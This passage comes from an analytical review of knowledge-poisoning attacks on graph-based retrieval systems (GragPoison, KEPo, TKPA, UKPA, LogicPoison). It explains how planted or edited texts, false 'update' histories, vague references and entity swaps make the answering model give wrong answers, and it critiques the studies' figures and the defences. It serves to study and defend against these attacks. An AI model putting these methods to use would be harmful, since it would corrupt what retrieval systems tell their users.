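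Temporal ordering, wording that places the false relation later in time than the true one, added 18.3 points on average. The ranking rules don't explain this, because local search does not sort by date. The effect presumably arises when a language model reconciles the two claims, either while condensing the descriptions of Calder Works or while writing the answer. Undated claims that name two different insurers contradict each other, but if the text says that Vantry replaced the other insurer, both claims can be true and Vantry is the current one. Temporal ordering suits facts that change, such as insurers and head offices, but would be awkward for a fixed fact such as who built a bridge.

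Liang and colleagues ran most of these ablations (tests that remove or vary one part of the attack at a time) with an attacker who knows the graph, and so can see which relations the questions share and how well connected the true entity is. The gains measure each component's contribution under those conditions. A black-box attacker might gain less from the same three supporting relations, because he will sometimes attach them to a relation that no question uses.

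The effect of a larger corpus on the attack should depend on what the additional documents cover. If they concern unrelated subjects, the degrees of Northmoor and Calder Works stay the same, although there are more entities to select from. The poison becomes a smaller share of the corpus but stays as prominent in its own part of the graph. If the additional documents mention Northmoor, its degree rises and three supporting relations may no longer be enough. An operator therefore gets more protection from having many sources on the facts that matter than from the size of the corpus, which helps little by itself.

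Longer questions also have mixed effects. A three-hop question depends on three facts, and falsifying any one of them can spoil the answer, so the attacker has more chances to find a fact that other questions share. But if he falsifies an early step, he may have to supply two more before the false path reaches an answer. The system is also more likely to get a longer question wrong without an attack, which raises the untargeted rate.

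### When the questions share no facts

GragPoison needs fewer tokens per question than PoisonedRAG only if enough of the target questions share facts. If no two questions relied on the same fact, the greedy method would have to choose a separate relation for each question. Each false relation would still need 240 to 360 tokens of supporting text, which is more than PoisonedRAG uses per question. On the geographic set, GragPoison would lose its advantage if the average number of questions per text fell by about a third and the texts stayed the same length.

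How much sharing an attacker finds will depend on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants to damage one firm's reputation will target questions about that firm, which naturally share facts. One who wants wrong answers to a scattered list of questions will find much less overlap. Liang and colleagues' questions follow paths through a graph, and several hundred such paths are likely to cross fairly often. The average of 2.3 to 3.4 therefore reflects those question sets as much as the attack. In a study by He on a corpus of UK building regulations, where each question is tied to a particular provision, a GragPoison-style attack on LightRAG succeeded 22 times out of 150, compared with 33 for planted passages. The study used a stricter scoring rule, so a lack of shared relations cannot fully explain the low numbers.

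Sharing also has drawbacks for the attacker. A false insurer for Calder Works can alter the answer to any question about that insurance, including questions the attacker didn't target. More people will see false answers, so someone is more likely to notice. Finding the text behind the false relation and rebuilding the graph can then correct all the affected answers at once. With PoisonedRAG, removing the texts for one question leaves those for the others in place.

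### Errors that would have happened anyway

Liang and colleagues don't seem to report how many of their target questions the system got wrong before the attack, although their untargeted count includes them. If b is the error rate before the attack and p is the share of correct answers that the attack spoils, then, assuming that wrong answers stay wrong,

ASR = b + (1 − b)p, so p = (ASR − b) / (1 − b).

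For GragPoison's best result, b makes little difference to p. An ASR of 98% gives p = 97% if the system was wrong on 30% of the questions beforehand, and 96% if it was wrong on half. For an ASR of 58%, close to PoisonedRAG's rate on MuSiQue, p falls from 40% to 16% as b rises from 30% to 50%. Allowing for ordinary errors would therefore widen GragPoison's lead at its best and make the ablated version look weaker. If the system was already wrong on half the questions, an attack with no supporting relations and an ASR of at most 60% would have spoiled at most a fifth of the correct answers.

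Other results from the same study limit how large b can be. PoisonedRAG scored 34.7% on the geographic set with Llama 3.1-8B as the writer, so Microsoft GraphRAG's own error rate there was no higher than that, unless the poison happened to correct some mistakes. On the other three sets, the ceiling is above 50%, which rules out very little. The true values may well be lower, since the questions came from paths that exist in the graph.

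Counting only the wrong answers that the attacker chose would avoid most of this uncertainty, but it would be a harder test for GragPoison. One false head office can produce wrong answers to questions 2, 3 and 4, but to control those answers the attacker needs a false town, a false county and a false mayor. Sharing one relation still reduces the amount of text the attacker has to write, though the last step has to be specific to each question.

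Liang and colleagues did test a targeted version, but the targeted success rates they report for PoisonedRAG are identical to the untargeted ones. Both sets of figures can be right only if every wrong answer was the one the attacker chose. This is hard to believe of a system that answers multi-hop questions, and it is more likely that the same count appears twice. If so, the targeted comparison overstates PoisonedRAG's success, and GragPoison's lead in that test is larger than published.

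## False facts presented as updates to true ones

In GragPoison, the attacker adds a false relation beside the true one and tries to make it rank higher. In KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), the attacker repeats the true fact, claims that it held only until a certain date, and presents the false fact as its replacement. If the system retrieves both, they appear to the answering model as an older statement and a newer one instead of a contradiction.

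### Building the false history

The attacker in *KEPo* can't see the corpus or the graph, but he can query the system and read its answers. He starts by asking the target question. In the bridge example, the system might reply that Northmoor Mutual insures Calder Works, which built the Tarrow Bridge. This reply gives him both the answer he wants to replace and the builder's name, which GragPoison's black-box attacker has to guess.

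A language model then picks a fact to build on and the date when it was true, or infers a date if the question and answer contain none. The model writes a text in chronological order.

| Part of the text | In the bridge example |
|---|---|
| An invented earlier state | Calder Works once covered its own losses |
| A path to the true fact | Why the firm took out insurance |
| The true fact | Northmoor Mutual became the insurer |
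| A path to the false fact | Why that arrangement ended |
| The false fact | Vantry Assurance is the insurer now |

The last part cites an invented source that sounds authoritative and gives the date of the attack, which will usually be after the answering model's training data ends. GragPoison, an attack by Liang and colleagues, also dates its false relations later than the true ones. They argue that such dates make the model rely less on what it learned in training.

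The paper's example about diagnosing rectal cancer is simpler than this scheme. In three sentences and just under 90 words, it gives some early history of one kind of scan, casts doubt on the standard tests, and cites an invented 2024 report that favours the attacker's tests. It names two of the standard tests, MRI and colonoscopy, so extraction can attach the text to entities already in the graph.

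The experiments may have made the first step easier than it would be in practice. The published instructions for the writing model take the question and its correct answer as inputs, which suggests that the answer came from the benchmark. An attacker who relied on the system's replies would sometimes base his history on a wrong answer.

KEPo differs from GragPoison in that its false relation only has to fit into the context, even if local search ranks the true one higher. Suppose extraction produces two new relations, one between Vantry and Calder Works and one recording that Vantry replaced Northmoor. Calder Works and Northmoor then have degree 4 and Vantry has degree 2. If local search selects all three entities, the true insurance relation scores 4 + 4 = 8 and the false one 2 + 4 = 6. The attack has even raised the true relation's score, but the model can tell from the wording which insurer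 came later.

### Linking the poison for several questions

A second version of KEPo, for attackers with many target questions, links the separate poison texts. It selects the k pairs of false answers whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity. Texts connected by these pairs, directly or through other texts, form a group. A language model extracts triples from each text in the group to form a small subgraph. The attacker finds the best-connected entity in each subgraph, and the model writes invented relations between those entities.

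The measure of connection is degree centrality,

C_D(v) = deg(v) / (N − 1)

where deg(v) is the degree of entity v and N is the number of entities in the graph. In a subgraph of six entities, one with four relations scores 4/5 = 0.8. N is the same for every entity in a subgraph, so plain degree would pick the same one.

The extra relations are meant to merge several small poisoned communities into a larger one that ranks higher and whose false facts support one another. But the best-connected entity may well be genuine, because the attacker built each text around a true fact. Two poison texts about Calder Works are already connected through the Calder Works node, so extra relations between them should add little.

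When nano-GraphRAG answered questions about novels, the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of linked texts, levelled off after about five, and dipped slightly at eight. *KEPo* attributes the dip to weaker similarity between the texts. Across the graph systems, linking raised the average ASR by only 0.9 to 1.8 points. Linking also added a point on flat RAG, which has no communities, so some of the gain may come from the extra text alone.

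### What the perplexity formula shows

The theoretical case for KEPo is that lower conditional perplexity helps a false claim integrate into the graph. For a text Y that follows a text X,

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

where p(Y | X) is the probability that a language model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A value of 20 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a fair choice among 20.

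Let X be the true fact about Northmoor, and let the false claim about Vantry be 20 tokens long, with an average probability of 1/20 per token (all averages here are geometric means). Its conditional perplexity is 20. Now put a path of 20 tokens in front of it, with an average probability of 1/10. *KEPo* assumes that once the model has read the path, the false claim is almost certain to follow. The probability of the whole text is then about 10^(−20), and its conditional perplexity is

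(10^(−20))^(−1/40) = √10 ≈ 3.2

Other assumptions about the same false claim give different values.

| Text that follows the true fact | C-PPL |
|---|---|
| False claim alone | 20 |
| Path, then a claim that is certain | 3.2 |
| Path, then a claim at 1/5 per token | 7.1 |
| Path, then a claim still at 1/20 per token | 14.1 |
| 60 tokens of filler at 1/2 each, then a claim still at 1/20 | 3.6 |

In the last two rows, the false claim is exactly as surprising as it was alone. The value falls because the formula averages over more tokens, and the added ones are easier to predict. Enough predictable filler gives almost the same value as the paper's ideal path. Repeating the true fact, as KEPo also does, lowers the average further because a model can easily predict a copy of text already in its input.

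The rest of the fall depends on the assumption that the endpoint is almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the path is easy to predict from the true fact. A path in which firms review their insurance from time to time is easy to predict, but it leaves dozens of insurers possible. Naming Vantry in the path makes the endpoint predictable but the path harder to predict.

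The paper doesn't test whether perplexity affects graph integration. It reports no perplexity values for poison texts and doesn't count how many false triples joined genuine communities. It measures how high KEPo's poison ranks in LightRAG on the cancer guidelines, but gives no ranking figures for other attacks. The poison ranked first for about 5% of questions and in the top five for fewer than 40%. In local search, it was in the top ten for 69.1% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 57.4%. If every success required a place in the top ten, the attack succeeded about five times out of six when the poison ranked there, usually with other material ranked above it. This suggests that the poison has an advantage when the model writes the answer, which could exist without better graph integration.

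*PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the underlying idea more directly, using a similar attack on flat RAG that presents the false answer as the result of a recent event. A judge model scored how directly each poison text conflicted with known facts, on a scale from 0 to 3. The PURPOSE texts averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 on three question sets, compared with 2.6 to 2.9 for PoisonedRAG.

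They also built up the attack in stages and tested each stage on Natural Questions against AstuteRAG, a method that reconciles retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer supported the attacker's claim and no other. The bare claim succeeded 12% of the time. Adding an event to explain the change raised this to 26%. Making the event consistent with known facts, the ingredient closest to low perplexity, raised it only to 28%. Rewriting the text around the question and the false answer, with vague references to authority, raised it to 52%, and naming the sources raised it to 58%.

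### Success rates on graph systems

*KEPo* reports the following averages over the novels, the cancer guidelines and MuSiQue. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned texts and judged the responses. The KEPo column is for the version without links between texts.

| System | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-GraphRAG, local search | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% | 63.1% |
| nano-GraphRAG, global search | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% | 27.1% |
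| LightRAG, local search | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| LightRAG, global search | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% | 58.8% |

GragPoison was limited to one text per question here, so it couldn't spread its claims over several chunks, and the scoring was targeted. Its results here therefore don't contradict the 98% reported in its own study.

CorruptRAG is the most informative attack to compare with KEPo. It also plants a single text and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, starts from a statement that the true answer is outdated and that the latest data support the false one. KEPo outperforms it by 7.5 to 18.1 points, so a dated history adds roughly that much to a bare claim that the true answer is outdated.

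In global search, KEPo did far worse on MuSiQue than its average suggests. It succeeded on only 10.3% of MuSiQue questions, slightly below CorruptRAG's 10.8%, compared with 41.6% of the questions about novels and 43.3% of those about cancer. The answer to most MuSiQue questions is a single name, which a community summary can easily omit.

The last column gives the conditional rate:

conditional ASR = successful attacks on questions answered correctly before the attack / number of such questions

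Suppose the clean system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the attack succeeds on 38 of those and on 34 of the other 40, the ordinary ASR is 72% and the conditional rate is 38/60, or 63%. These counts are invented to match the first row of the table. KEPo's conditional rate is lower than its ordinary ASR on every system, so it succeeded more often on questions the clean system had got wrong, probably because there was little true evidence to contradict the poison.

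This correction removes most of KEPo's lead on the cancer guidelines. In nano-GraphRAG's local search, KEPo beat CorruptRAG by 29 points on the ordinary rate (63.2% to 34.2%) but by only 4 on the conditional rate (50.5% to 46.3%). In LightRAG, its lead on the conditional rate was below 2 points in both search modes. On the novels, KEPo still had a large lead in nano-GraphRAG's local search, with a conditional rate of 59.2% against 34.6%.

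### Text length, paths and models

The success rate on the novels in nano-GraphRAG rose quickly as the poison text grew to about 100 words, then rose more slowly, and barely changed beyond 120 words. According to *KEPo*, texts under 60 words are too short to describe both the true fact and the false one.

Text length complicates the main ablation, in which the experimenters removed one or both paths. They ran it on the novels in LightRAG.

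| Version of the text | Local search | Global search |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| No path from the earlier state to the true fact | 45.4% | 38.7% |
| No path from the true fact to the false one | 46.5% | 33.2% |
| Neither path | 36.6% | 29.3% |

Without the paths, KEPo did about as well as PoisonedRAG, which scored 36.8% in local search and 28.8% in global search on the same questions. In local search, the path to the true fact mattered about as much as the path to the false fact, which is odd because only the path to the false fact explains why the answer changed. Each path is roughly 20 to 30 words long, so removing one also shortens the text in the range where length makes a difference. Replacing a path with true sentences of the same length about the same entities would separate the effect of the path's content from the effect of length.

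The choice of model for writing the poison mattered more in global search than in local search. When Qwen3-14B wrote the poison for LightRAG instead of GPT-4o, the rate on the novels fell from 50.7% to 41.3% in global search, but only from 63.3% to 60.5% in local search. The experimenters also had four other models write LightRAG's answers: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1-8B. In each search mode, the rates for these models differed by less than 5 percentage points on any question set.

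Stronger models may behave differently when explicitly prompted to resolve conflicts. The attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded against AstuteRAG on Natural Questions 71% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but only 9% with GPT-5.2. However, every update in that test was false, so a model that rejected all updates would have scored perfectly.

### Why distrusting updates is not a solution

Many operators add retrieval to a language model so that its answers can be more recent than its training data. A system that rejects anything contradicting the established answer will reject Vantry's false contract, but it will also reject a real one when Calder Works changes insurer.

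Outdated documents can do as much harm as forged ones. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and gave models genuine documents from before each reversal. In one test, a single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even without an instruction to follow it. Across models and subjects, the models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials. Making models generally suspicious of updates would make them less likely to follow these up-to-date documents and would not stop them from following outdated ones.

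Dates are not a reliable guide either. In the same study, re-ranking documents partly by recency reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make the method rank outdated evidence higher. KEPo gives its false fact the date of the attack, so a preference for recent documents would help the attacker.

An explicit statement of when old guidance had stopped applying helped the models much more than dates alone, which had little effect. With such a statement, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. Ahmed and colleagues recommend recording when guidance stops applying, where possible. But KEPo's text also includes a statement that the true answer no longer applies, and a model that follows genuine statements of this kind will probably follow forged ones too.

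An operator could accept updates only for facts that change over time, such as who insures a firm. Wang and colleagues sorted their questions into those about changeable facts and those about fixed ones, and averaged the results over five answering models. Against AstuteRAG, their attack succeeded on 53% of changeable-fact questions and 38% of fixed-fact questions in HotpotQA, but on 32% and 36% in Natural Questions. For a fixed fact, the attacker can invent a discovery instead of a change. Real discoveries also overturn settled answers, as the medical reversals show.

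Building regulations are one example of this problem, because official amendments regularly replace old values. He planted invented amendment notices in LightRAG for three provisions and ran each case three times on two versions of the corpus. All 18 answers repeated the invented notice, and the scoring rule often counted them as correct. Even without an attack, the system failed to name the governing document in both questions that asked which document a value belonged to.

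An amendment's wording doesn't show whether it is real, and the three text-level defences tried against KEPo hardly changed its success rate. He recommends authenticating documents before indexing and requiring answers to state the edition and commencement date they rely on. Wang and colleagues likewise call for checking that an update is traceable and valid at the time. In a graph, this means storing each relation with its source and date.

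Requiring a second source before accepting an update would stop some forgeries, but it would also delay genuine updates, because the first report of a real change is initially the only one. An attacker who can plant one document can often plant another to confirm it.

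## Small edits to documents already in the corpus

PoisonedRAG, GragPoison and KEPo all add text, so the true statement stays in the corpus and the false one has to compete with it. An attacker who can edit a document can replace the true statement with a false one. The true statement then never reaches the graph unless another document repeats it.

In the bridge example, an added relation between Vantry Assurance and Calder Works ranked third, too low for a context with room for two relations. Suppose the attacker instead changes two words in the trade notice so that it names Vantry as the insurer. The true relation disappears, Calder Works keeps its degree of 3, and Vantry has degree 1. If local search selects the bridge, Calder Works and Vantry, the construction relation scores 3 + 2 = 5 and the false one scores 1 + 3 = 4. No other relation links two of the selected entities, so both fit,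 and the attacker doesn't need to add supporting relations.

Wen and colleagues developed two attacks that only edit documents already in the corpus. Their Targeted Knowledge Poisoning Attack (TKPA) changes the answers to chosen questions, while their Universal Knowledge Poisoning Attack (UKPA) makes the system worse at answering questions in general.

### Choosing which passages to rewrite

TKPA begins with a question. A language model lists the entities in it, and the attacker picks one as the target. He then calculates a vulnerability score for every community that contains the target:

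V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the target's degree within the community. C is its betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other entities pass through it. L is the length of the community summary. The attacker chooses the community with the highest score.

The numerator is large when many of the community's facts involve the target or connect through it. The denominator penalises long summaries, on the theory that they take more editing to distort. This penalty is mild because it uses the natural logarithm of the summary's length. Doubling a summary from 200 to 400 tokens raises the denominator only from 5.3 to 6.0. The emphasis on summaries suits the pipeline Wen and colleagues describe, in which the model answers from community summaries, as in global search.

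The Leiden algorithm puts each entity in one community per level, so the attacker chooses between smaller and larger communities that contain the same target. If the target is Calder Works, a small community might contain the firm, the bridge, Northmoor Mutual and Port Ansel. A larger one adds the river, Northmoor's two other clients and eight entities linked to Port Ansel.

| | Small community | Larger community |
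|---|---|---|
| Entities | 4 | 15 |
| Degree of Calder Works | 3 | 3 |
| Summary length in tokens | 200 | 400 |
| V, if C is the share of paths (1.00 and 0.56) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| V, if C is the number of paths (3 and 51) | 3.0 | 34.7 |

The small community wins if betweenness is a share and loses badly if it is a count. The published formula leaves this open.

The choice may not matter much, because the attacker next keeps only the source chunks for the target, its immediate neighbours and the relations among them. Both communities contain all three of Calder Works's neighbours, so in this example he gets the same chunks either way. Wen and colleagues don't test the attack without the community step.

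He then ranks the remaining chunks by

0.5 G + 0.3 S + 0.2 A

where G is the PageRank of the chunk's entity among the target's neighbours, S is the chunk's similarity to the question, and A measures the emotional tone of the text. Each is scaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4o rewrites the top chunks, altering facts or tone while keeping the style, and the attacker substitutes them for the originals. The changes take effect when the operator next builds the graph.

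### How well the targeted edits worked

Wen and colleagues tested TKPA on Microsoft GraphRAG, using GPT-4o-mini to build the graph. The three test documents were *The Little Prince* and the Wikipedia articles on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the Japanese asset price bubble. GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 multi-hop questions per document, and people reviewed them. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the system had given the poisoned answer.

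| Document | TKPA | PoisonedRAG | Words edited by TKPA, minimum | Words edited by TKPA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 48 | 155 |
| Financial crisis | 89.5% | 68.9% | 76 | 325 |
| Japanese bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 113 | 334 |

TKPA had a 93.1% success rate across all the questions about a 94,496-word book, changing an average of 155 words. The paper's headline result pairs that rate with 48 changed words, but 48 is the minimum for the book, probably for the question that needed the least editing, so the average is the fairer figure. It is about as much text as five PoisonedRAG passages contain in their persuasive parts, which are usually 30 words each. On the two Wikipedia articles, TKPA changed more than twice as many words.

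The total of 94,496 is also doubtful. *The Little Prince* has roughly 17,000 words in English, so the figure is probably a count of characters. In that case, 48 words would be about 0.3% of the book instead of the reported 0.055%, and 155 words would be about 0.9%.

The samples are small. A rate of 93.1% corresponds to 27 successes out of 29, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 98%. No single sample of 20 to 30 can give a rate of 89.5% or 91.2%, so those rates may be averages over several runs. TKPA's lead of at least 20 points over PoisonedRAG on all three documents is better evidence than any single rate.

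Most of the effect came from a few chunks. Rewriting only the top-ranked chunk succeeded 55.8% of the time, rewriting two succeeded 81.3%, and rewriting three succeeded 91.2%. Rewriting more than three added little. This is roughly what one would expect for multi-hop questions, whose facts are spread over several chunks. In the bridge example, the local history would rank high for similarity to the question, while the trade notice, which never mentions the bridge, might come second or third. An attacker who edits only the history can change the builder it names but not the record of who insures Calder Works.

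The ranking formula seems to matter less. Equal weights succeeded 89.8% of the time, about one question fewer across all three documents. Ranking by tone alone still succeeded 51.7% of the time, although emotional tone has little obvious connection to whether a chunk contains the relevant fact. Much of the attack's strength may therefore come from restricting the edits to the target's neighbourhood and having a capable model rewrite the text. Choosing chunks at random from that neighbourhood would show how much the ranking adds.

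Each test also used a single document, in which many facts probably appear only once or twice. If a newspaper archive in the same corpus also named Northmoor as the insurer, editing the trade notice would leave the true relation in place, and the false one would again compete with it. An attacker using TKPA would then have to find and rewrite every copy, or be in the same weaker position as an attacker who adds text.

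### What the attacker has to see

Wen and colleagues call their attacker "gray-box" because he knows how the system works but can't see the finished graph. He would therefore have to calculate TKPA's scores on a graph he builds himself, which might differ from the operator's. His graph would depend on the extraction model, the prompts and the chunk size, and even with the same settings a second build can differ from the first.

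These differences might not weaken the attack much if the attacker only needs to know which passages discuss Calder Works, since almost any graph of the corpus would show that. They could matter more for the choice of community, which depends on exact links and summary lengths. A test could measure how much less effective TKPA becomes when the attacker plans his edits on one graph and the operator builds another with a different model.

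*KEPo* leaves the attacks out of its comparisons because of their "white-box database requirement", which refers to the attacker's access to the documents. Even an attacker who can't see the graph has to read the relevant text before editing it, whereas KEPo's attacker can work without reading the corpus. Anyone can read a Wikipedia article, but a company's internal files are much harder to access unless the attacker works there.

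UKPA doesn't need a graph of the whole corpus, but it goes through every chunk. That is a modest requirement for a single article, but if the corpus comes from hundreds of websites, the attacker would need permission to edit most of them or would have to limit the damage to the sources he controls.

### Breaking the references between mentions

UKPA uses no target question. It targets words such as "it" or "the firm", which the extraction model must connect to a named entity. GPT-4o identifies these references in each chunk and writes alternative versions that make the references vaguer, reorder clauses or slightly change the form of a name. The versions must remain fluent, keep the local meaning and change only a few words.

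Suppose the first sentence of the trade notice names Calder Works, and the second reports that Northmoor Mutual insures "the company". The attacker replaces "the company" with a phrase that could describe any contractor. A person reading the whole notice would probably still understand that the phrase refers to Calder Works, but the extraction model may create a separate node for an unnamed contractor and attach the insurance to that node.

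The graph now has two disconnected pieces, one containing the bridge, Calder Works and Port Ansel, and the other containing Northmoor and its clients. A program starting from the bridge can reach the builder but not the insurer. Local search may still select Northmoor because the question is about insurance, but the graph lists three clients for Northmoor and doesn't identify any of them as the builder. The answering model may guess or reply that it can't tell, even though the corpus contains no false statement about who insures whom.

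This is entity fragmentation, where facts about one real entity are spread across several nodes. It also happens without an attack, as with the separate node for Jon Márquez. Duplicates do little harm if they fall into the same community, which is likely when they share neighbours. But the unnamed contractor's only neighbour is Northmoor, so it might end up far from Calder Works.

Fragmentation may do less damage when the answering model also receives the original text. If local search includes the trade notice as a chunk, the model may be able to resolve the vague phrase. The same applies to HippoRAG 2, which supplies whole passages. Its synonym links would probably also reconnect "Calder Works" with "Calder Works Ltd", but not with "a contractor". Wen and colleagues tested only Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG.

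To choose among the alternative versions of a chunk, the attacker extracts entities and relations from both the original and each edited version and calculates

I = 0.25 E + 0.25 R + 0.5 (1 − S)

E and R measure how many entities and relations appear in one extraction but not the other, and S is the cosine similarity between the two texts. The version with the highest score goes into the corpus.

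Wen and colleagues say the last term keeps the edited text close in meaning to the original, but the formula as printed has the opposite effect. If the similarity falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the term rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so the score rewards a change in meaning. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, some of the wrong answers may come from altered facts instead of broken references. The limit on the number of changed words doesn't rule this out, since changing one word can reverse a statement.

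Extraction also adds error to the score. A model can extract slightly different entities from the same text on different runs, so even an unchanged chunk could receive a positive score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions partly selects for this random variation.

### How much of the graph changed

Wen and colleagues applied UKPA to *The Little Prince* and the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, changing 32 words in the first and 60 in the second. They compared the graphs from before and after the edits using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so identical graphs score 1.

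| System and document | Entities, before and after | Relations, before and after | Entity Jaccard | Relation (edge) Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 347, 327 | 379, 390 | 0.4100 | 0.1581 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104, 97 | 119, 121 | 0.4255 | 0.2121 |
| LightRAG, war article | 436, 405 | 388, 378 | 0.2899 | 0.0789 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163, 131 | 175, 167 | 0.2783 | 0.1362 |

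The lowest overlap was between LightRAG's two graphs of the war article, which shared only 56 relations. The original graph had 388 relations and the edited one had 378, giving a Jaccard similarity of 56 / (388 + 378 − 56) = 0.0789. The original graph lost 332 relations after 60 words changed, or more than five per changed word.

Not all of that can be attributed to the attack. Wen and colleagues don't report comparing two graphs built from the same unedited article, so it is impossible to tell how many relations would have changed anyway. According to Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025), in *ATOM*, current methods that build graphs with little or no task-specific training often produce different graphs when run repeatedly on the same text. Their own method, which first splits the text into single facts, was about 33% more stable than the methods they compared it with. Setting the temperature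 doesn't solve the problem. In *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026), repeated runs under the same conditions still gave different numbers of entities, different descriptions and different links to the source chunks.

It is harder to say how low the overlap between clean builds would be. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports average Jaccard similarities of 0.79 and 0.89 between repeated extractions of claims from a single piece of model-written reasoning. If clean builds of the war article agreed that closely, UKPA would have caused most of the damage. But those extractions yielded only about 25 claims each, while a graph of a long article combines the results of many chunks. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) found much less agreement, with exactly matching triples rarely recurring across ten runs in which GPT-4.1-mini listed facts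 about the same entity from memory. Extraction from a fixed text should vary less than that. The overlap between clean builds could lie anywhere between these results.

The relation figures also count the same changes more than once. If the comparison uses exact names, an entity that appears as "Russian forces" in one graph and "Russian Armed Forces" in the next counts as lost, along with every relation it had. In Microsoft GraphRAG, 56% of the war article's entities survived. If the two ends of a relation survived independently, both would survive 32% of the time. The observed survival rate for relations was 28%. Most of the lost relations could therefore result from changed entity names, whether or not the facts changed.

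The entity counts don't clearly support the proposed mechanism either. Splitting one entity into several should increase the number of nodes, as Wen and colleagues predict, but the number fell in all four graphs. The extraction model may have omitted vague references instead of creating new nodes for them. This would still remove true relations, but it would leave gaps in the graph instead of the duplicate nodes expected from fragmentation.

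### The fall in accuracy

The accuracy results are better evidence that UKPA does harm, because Wen and colleagues also tested something close to a control, an attack that replaced words with synonyms without targeting references. That attack also required rebuilding the graph, so its results should include any errors caused by rebuilding.

| System | No attack | Synonym replacement | UKPA |
|---|---|---|---|
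| Microsoft GraphRAG | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| LightRAG | 90% | 85% | 45% |

All these rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions. If there were 20, Microsoft GraphRAG's correct answers fell from 19 to 17 after synonym replacement and from 19 to 10 after UKPA. Rebuilding the graph with synonyms substituted lost only two correct answers, so ordinary variation between builds is unlikely to explain the loss of nine. The comparison would be stronger with a larger sample, because the 95% confidence interval for 10 correct answers out of 20 runs from about 30% to 70%. It would also be stronger if the paper reported how many words the synonym attack changed.

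The corpus size quoted with this result, 134,072 words, may actually be a count of characters. UKPA selects an edit for every chunk. With chunks of 1,200 tokens, an article of 134,072 words would have about 150 chunks, and 60 changed words could reach fewer than half of them. An article of 134,072 characters would have about 28 chunks, which allows roughly two changed words in each. That fits the finding that an edit distance of up to three was enough for the full drop in accuracy, and that larger edits only made the text less natural. The 60 words would then be about 0.3% of the article, rather than the reported 0.045%. Edits to nearly every chunk would also help explain the loss of nine answers out of 20.

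### Swapping one real entity for another

LogicPoison, an attack by Xiao and colleagues (2026), swaps entities of the same type, such as one firm for another. The swaps are meant to break the links that multi-hop reasoning follows while leaving the text superficially normal. Unlike UKPA, which makes references vague, LogicPoison keeps every name clear but puts some of them in the wrong sentences.

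Suppose the corpus also describes Dunmere Foundry, which built a pier and has a different insurer. The attacker swaps the two firms' names in the passages about the bridge and the pier but leaves the insurance notices unchanged. The graph now contains a path from the Tarrow Bridge through Dunmere Foundry to Dunmere's insurer. Both relations connect entities of the right types, and the second relation is true. The model can give a complete, confident answer that names the wrong insurer.

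The attacker has to leave some mentions unchanged, because the swap breaks the chain only where an altered passage has to connect to an unaltered one. If the attacker exchanged the two names everywhere, the graph would link the bridge to Dunmere Foundry and Dunmere Foundry to Northmoor Mutual. The system would give the wrong builder but still name the right insurer, because only the builder's name in the path would have changed. Repeating the construction fact in several documents would offer some protection, because any copy the attacker missed would still connect the bridge to its real builder.

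Swaps could also escape some of the measurements used for UKPA. In this example, the graph has the same entities as before, so its entity Jaccard is 1, and the bridge and the pier have the same degrees. Only the two construction relations differ. An operator watching for new names or a sudden rise in the number of nodes would see nothing unusual.

### Why editing and adding are hard to compare

To edit existing text, an attacker needs access to the particular documents that hold the facts, whereas adding text requires only a source that the system will index. But an edit puts the false claim in a document that is already trusted. The provenance record for Vantry's relation to Calder Works would point to the insurance trade paper, where an operator would look to confirm it. The text detectors that Wen and colleagues tried found almost none of the edits.

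An edited document is also harder to recover from than a planted one. After GragPoison, the operator can delete the planted documents and rebuild the graph, and the true relations will still be there. Deleting the edited trade notice removes the false insurer but doesn't restore the true one, so the operator needs an earlier copy of the notice. A method that repairs answers by looking for a true relation elsewhere in the graph also fails if the attacker has removed the only one.

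The number of edited words doesn't reliably indicate the extent of this kind of damage. Suppose a ten-sentence profile names Calder Works only in its first sentence and uses "it" in the other nine. Changing the name could move all ten facts to another node, while an edit of the same length to the last "it" could move only one. The word count for TKPA also includes changes of style and tone that may not alter any relations.

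A count of lost relations would be more informative, provided it excluded those that also disappear when the operator rebuilds the graph from clean text. Even then, some lost relations would matter more than others. To answer the bridge question, the system needs the link between Calder Works and its insurer, but not the link between the bridge and the river.

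## False triples added directly to a knowledge graph

GragPoison, KEPo, TKPA and UKPA all rely on a language model to turn the attacker's text into relations. Systems that answer from an existing graph, such as Wikidata (which volunteers edit) or Freebase (an older public collection of facts), skip that step. An attacker who can write to such a graph chooses the entities and the relation directly, but loses the room a document has for dates, invented sources and persuasion.

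### Completing a false path

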